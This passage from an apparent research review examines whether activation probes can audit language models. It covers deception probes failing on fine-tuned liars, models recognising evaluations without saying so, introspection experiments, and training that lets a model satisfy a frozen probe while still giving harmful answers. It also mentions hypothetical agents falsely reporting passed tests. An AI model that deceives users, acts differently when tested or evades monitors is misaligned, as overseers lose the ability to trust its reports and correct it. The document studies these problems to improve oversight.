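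A probe on the text would not have revealed the decline. When Laubrock moved probes between a base model and its final version, the average loss was at most 0.15 d′ at the text's tokens, but 0.7 to 1.9 d′ at the last token of the prompt in the upper third of the layers. Many of the text probes had nearly perfect scores, which could hide a small loss. Scores on the short chats were further from perfect, but the largest loss there was still only 0.16 d′.

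#### The patching evidence

To find what had changed, Laubrock patched activations at chosen tokens between the base version of a model and the version after supervised fine-tuning. These are the d′ values on textbook summaries for patches at layer 16 of 32:

| Version receiving the patch | No patch | Text tokens replaced | Tokens after the text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
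| Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | −0.12 | Little change | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | −0.50 | Little change | 0.04 |

The tokens after the text contain the question and the cue for the answer. The fine-tuned Apertus model regained its ability to judge the texts when given the base model's activations at these later tokens, but not when given those for the text itself. By the middle of the network, the difference between the versions was therefore in how the activations at the later tokens had incorporated the information.

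The evidence is less consistent in layers below the middle. In Apertus, the text's own activations carried part of the difference up to layer 12, while in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer. The base Apertus model did worse with the fine-tuned activations than the fine-tuned model did by itself, so a patched model can behave in ways that neither version does.

Another experiment joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. With its first eight layers from the fine-tuned version and the remaining 24 from the base version, Apertus had a d′ of −0.50. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the final step of producing an answer.

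Post-training can also improve a model's judgments without improving the probe's score, as it did for the negated statements mentioned earlier. The base models' own judgments of these statements had a d′ of 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the test's maximum of 4.54 in Apertus.

Patching again found the improvement at the tokens after the statement, from about the middle of the network onwards. But in OLMo 2, patching the statement's own activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how this model represented a negated statement, as well as how it used the result. The probe at the last token had a perfect score before and after fine-tuning, so its score did not reveal either change.

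#### Two thousand examples that reversed a judgment

A small amount of training can change how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts correctly labelled as human- or AI-written. This raised the d′ of the model's answers to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the summaries. When the labels were random, d′ was −0.06 and 0.03, respectively.

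Fine-tuning on news with the correct labels made the model worse than chance on the chats, with a d′ of −0.58. The model applied what it had learned from the news, but some features that distinguish AI writing there point the other way in chat messages. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model still detected who had written the chats, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42 before fine-tuning. Probes on the text also transferred between the two versions with almost no loss, so an operator who tested only the probes would have found nothing wrong.

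#### Why a passed probe test is not enough

The same could happen to a self-check. A correctness probe at the end of an answer can stay accurate even if the model no longer uses the information at that position when it later judges the answer.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, approved 68% of its own wrong answers in the experiments described earlier. Suppose an upgraded version approved 90% of its own, while a probe at the answer still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before. The probe would pass its test, even though the share of errors the model caught had fallen from 32% to 10%.

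An operator therefore needs to repeat the causal tests and also compare the model's verdicts on its own answers before and after the upgrade. If the new version has the same architecture as the old one and was trained from its weights, patching between them can help locate a change. Laubrock tested how models judged texts and statements they had not written, so we don't yet know how often upgrades change a model's use of its self-evaluation signals in this way.

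## Why probes do not read intent directly

Researchers can't observe a model's intent, so they can't label it. They label examples by the prompt's instructions or the model's response, and train a probe to predict those labels. A deception probe can therefore be accurate without showing that a model meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose a model says something false. Its activations may represent the concept of deception, as they would if it were summarising a novel about a con artist. The model may also be disposed to say false things in certain circumstances, as a model would be if researchers had fine-tuned it to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. Neither is an intention to deceive, which requires the model to say something false because of what the listener will then believe.

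*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) draws a similar distinction using research on animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs, and would play differently against someone who is never fooled. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden is harder to classify. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is visibly sceptical.

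Applying the same test to a language model requires running the model several times with different listeners and incentives. A probe score comes from a single run, so it can't replace that comparison.

### The best case for deception probes

The strongest evidence for deception probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Cooney, Africa and Irving re-implemented the method at AISI in *Did you lie?* (2026). Each training example combines a system prompt calling for honesty or deception with a factual statement cut off five words before its end. The probe learns to distinguish the two conditions using the activations at the last five remaining tokens. In use, it averages its score over the model's reply, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

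Cutting the statement short usually removes the words that make it true or false, so the probe can't just learn to recognise false sentences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on quite different material, including role-play and a simulated trading job. In the trading job, the model can break company policy by acting on an insider tip. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie in reply.

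They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. So a probe trained on short factual statements seemed to work in settings absent from its training data, as we would expect if it detected something common to many kinds of deception.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless replies exceed it, but the code pooled the tokens from all those replies and set it so that 1% of tokens exceed it. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in the role-play data, down from 96% but still far better than chance.

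#### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on a wider range of lies. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and added system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, for reasons ranging from pressure to role-play. They tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. This measure averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. Detection generally worked better on more capable models.

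It worked much worse on models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. The researchers trained 13 of these from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One kind assumes that the user is a woman. When it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word forms, but it denies knowing the user's gender if the user asks. These are the median results for three detectors:

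| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it lied in its last message. The last detector classifies the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" in response to 50 unrelated questions, without using activations.

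The first probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. It also did poorly when a system prompt rather than fine-tuning produced the gender behaviour, so the type of lie was itself a problem. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the system prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

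A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gives an advantage to any detector that reads the reasoning.

Other benchmarks give similar evidence. On Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies, earlier probes and question-based detectors performed near chance in many settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to carry over from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. A probe would be most valuable in those cases, because a text monitor could catch the others.

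### What the labels mean

Even a perfect score on these tests would be hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues examined several scenarios researchers use to produce deception and found simpler explanations for much of the behaviour.

One explanation is role-play. In a prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a possible security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that they were. Under MASK's rules, this reply is dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Gemini may have been playing a character without trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The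 same doubt applies to the trading scenario, whose prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

Another explanation is that the model is following instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which the test would count as deception. But it then added that it had answered wrongly on purpose to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to reveal.

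Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when simply asked to stop role-playing. A model that sincerely believes it is Qwen isn't lying when it says so, even though it would call itself Gemini in another conversation.

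Some deceptive behaviour may be a habit. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past a monitor. This could reflect a plan to fool the monitor, or just a writing style that training had rewarded.

#### Beliefs are hard to label too

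Some researchers try to detect lying instead, which they define as saying something one believes to be false. Lying in this sense requires a belief but not a purpose. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the relevant beliefs. One model had learned to treat every user as a woman, but on new tasks it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

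Their own models did better. On new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, the intended gender showed up in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for the other. But they verified the beliefs mainly by reading the models' reasoning. Establishing that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method already detects, and these may not include the lies that matter most.

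We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants. If a hungry dog walks past unattended food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. A language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are words.

There may also be no single signal for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each move through a general search of possible positions, with no internal representation of "discovered attack". Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in a model's behaviour without a common internal cause.

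A deception probe may detect the topic of deception, an instruction to play a part, or the model's recognition that a statement is false, rather than an intent to deceive. For instance, ordinary text about cheating scored high on the reward-hacking direction described earlier.

### A model that marks the prompts it takes for tests

Evaluation awareness has the same labelling problem. A prompt may come from a benchmark without the model recognising it as a test, and a real user's question may look like one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore trained a model to provide the label itself. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it.)

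Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. In the main tests, the researchers used a system prompt that identified the model as a member of the fictional family.

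The model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 14.8% on ordinary user conversations, and only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the system prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. When the prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. The symbol therefore does depend on whether the model thinks it is being evaluated, but without a hint it appears mostly on exam-style questions.

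Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. They built all their methods on the original Qwen, so none had any information about the symbol's meaning. The table shows the AUROCs of the best of ten linear probes and of a contrastive direction, which came from pairs of prompts that described either a test or real use:

| Test data | Best probe | Contrastive direction |
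|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

All four contrastive directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. Two methods that turn activations into words did little better than the probes. The best of 22 Jacobian Lens readouts had a median of 0.717, and the best Activation Oracle readout had a median of 0.632. These two figures probably overstate how well the methods would do on new data, because each is the best of several attempts.

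The high scores on BBH are misleading because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the wording of the prompt.

The contrastive direction in the table could still change the model's behaviour. Steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering away lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without indicating when it will occur naturally. The signals described earlier are the opposite case, because probes can read them but the model does not use them.

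These results come from one model, and they don't show that its evaluation awareness can't be read. The probes were frozen while fine-tuning changed the model, so they may have failed partly because its representations drifted. The model's use of the symbol is also a behaviour, and could partly reflect a learned association with exam formats. But the cues were conspicuous, which should have made the probes' task easy.

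#### Why this weakens an audit

An audit that compares two versions of a model on stored test prompts relies on both versions treating the prompts like real requests. Suppose the old version refuses 80% of the harmful test prompts and the new one refuses 95%. The new version may be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests and more careful when it recognises one. In the second case, the improvement could disappear with real users.

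A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI results on two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of cases. An auditor who counted only those mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had declined.

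Adding a line that describes the interaction as real use does not reliably fix the problem either. In the model with the symbol, the rate on MMLU was still 98.3% with the line added.

Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might lie in easily detectable ways while a deception probe is being tested and more subtly afterwards. They know of no direct study of this risk.

### Can models report their own states?

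If models could reliably report their own intentions, those reports could serve as the missing labels. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can report states that the experimenter controls. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations. Lindsey then added the activation pattern for a word such as "dust" on some trials and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

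At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested intent more directly. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and made up a reason for having said it. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer had no such effect.

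The model's reports about its intentions depend partly on its earlier activations. But they make poor labels for training probes, because the model claimed an intention that the experimenter had planted. The reports also miss too many injections. With 100 injected trials and 100 normal ones, a 20% detection rate and no false positives would give 20 correct positive labels and 180 negative ones, of which 80 would be wrong.

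#### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments don't establish introspection in a strong sense. They say that a model's report must first draw on internal states that can't be inferred from the input, and second come from a representation of those states, not just from their ordinary effects. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activation values were unusually large would meet only the first condition.

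Some earlier studies didn't meet even that requirement. They labelled texts according to a model's activations and asked the model to predict the labels of new texts from examples. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input's word embeddings predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, so Singh and colleagues added a different control. In some trials, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, with few false positives on normal trials, but they often reported an injected thought in the new trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't distinguish it from an injected thought. They may have detected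 only that something was odd.

This doesn't refute Lindsey's results. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their control on the Claude models that Lindsey tested. Lindsey also required the model to name the injected concept, which it couldn't do just by detecting something unusual. Opus 4.1 could sometimes copy a sentence correctly while naming an unrelated word injected at the same tokens, so it wasn't always confusing injected thoughts with text. But injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, which could help it give the right name. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state.

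A model may need very little to correctly report a change in its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in pre-training, a linear probe located the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even on the untrained model, the probe reached 37.2%, so the disturbance leaves an obvious trace in the activations. Moving the disturbance from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the finished model's accuracy to 37.7%.

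Success at finding such a trace is weak evidence that a model could report an intention, because an intention may leave no comparable trace. A model that is deceiving its users would also have a reason to misreport its intentions. Self-reports are therefore evidence to weigh alongside a probe's readings, but they can't yet be used as labels to train or validate a probe.

### When the probe score becomes a training target

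A developer with a deception probe might want to train the model until its score stays low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests what happens. The researchers used probe scores as a training signal for a Llama model whose refusals they had removed and for a Mistral model with no safety training. They compared a frozen probe, a probe that they updated after each training step, and one that they retrained from scratch each time. The table shows the results for a single linear probe:

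| Probe used in training | Harmful answers | AUROC of a new probe afterwards (Mistral / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Common | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Frozen | Remained common | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Updated | Much less common | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Retrained | Similar to updated | 0.88 / 0.90 |

With the frozen probe, training reduced the penalty for harmful-looking activations to zero, but the model kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together until both lay on the probe's harmless side, so a harmless score no longer indicated a harmless answer. Updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90° to follow the activations, so the model couldn't satisfy them as easily.

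The last column shows that new probes could still detect harmful content after every kind of training, but retraining made that content harder to detect in some later layers.

Even the successful training didn't give the models a recognisable aim of avoiding harm. The training signal specified which activations to avoid but not what a good answer would be. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers, especially Mistral's, were disrupted text.

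The same approach raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on MASK from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers remained coherent and often challenged false premises. But Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply to MASK, so the score may have risen partly because the model became less likely to play a dishonest character. Probes trained on Liars' Bench separated honest from dishonest MASK answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 before training and about 0.70 afterwards.

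People can train models to evade internal monitors. If a developer used a probe in training the new version of a model, a low score from that probe is not evidence that the model has improved. An auditor would need a new probe, fitted to labelled examples from the new version, as well as tests of the model's behaviour.

### What would strengthen an inference about intent

Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be easier to study than chatbots, because their actions can contradict what they say. Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests, one fails, and the agent tells the user they all passed. A deception probe gives the report a high score. The agent may have meant to mislead the user, but it may also have misread the output or repeated a phrase that usually ends such reports.

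The first baseline to try is a classifier that uses only the transcript. If it predicts false reports as well as the probe does, the probe's score adds little evidence about what happens inside the model. The first words of the BBH prompts show how much a simple text feature can explain.

Causal tests can then show whether the signal affects what the agent reports. Researchers could reduce the signal and see whether the agent starts to report the failure, using random changes of the same size as a control. They should also vary the situation. If the agent reports honestly when the user is about to rerun the tests, or when a failure would have no consequences for it, the false report looks more like a means to an end. If it claims success regardless, habit is the better explanation. Neither kind of test is enough alone, because steering along a direction can change behaviour even when that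 direction is useless for detection.

The probe should also work in settings not used to design it, with its threshold fixed in advance. For deception, these settings should include several types of lie and models that learned to lie through training, because success on prompted lies has been a poor predictor of success on either.

Agreement between methods is most useful when they could fail for different reasons. A deception probe trained on cases where the model admitted its plan in writing will agree with a monitor that reads the writing, and both may miss deception that the model doesn't admit. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, some descriptions of the activations mentioned deception, but attribution graphs supported a more innocent explanation.
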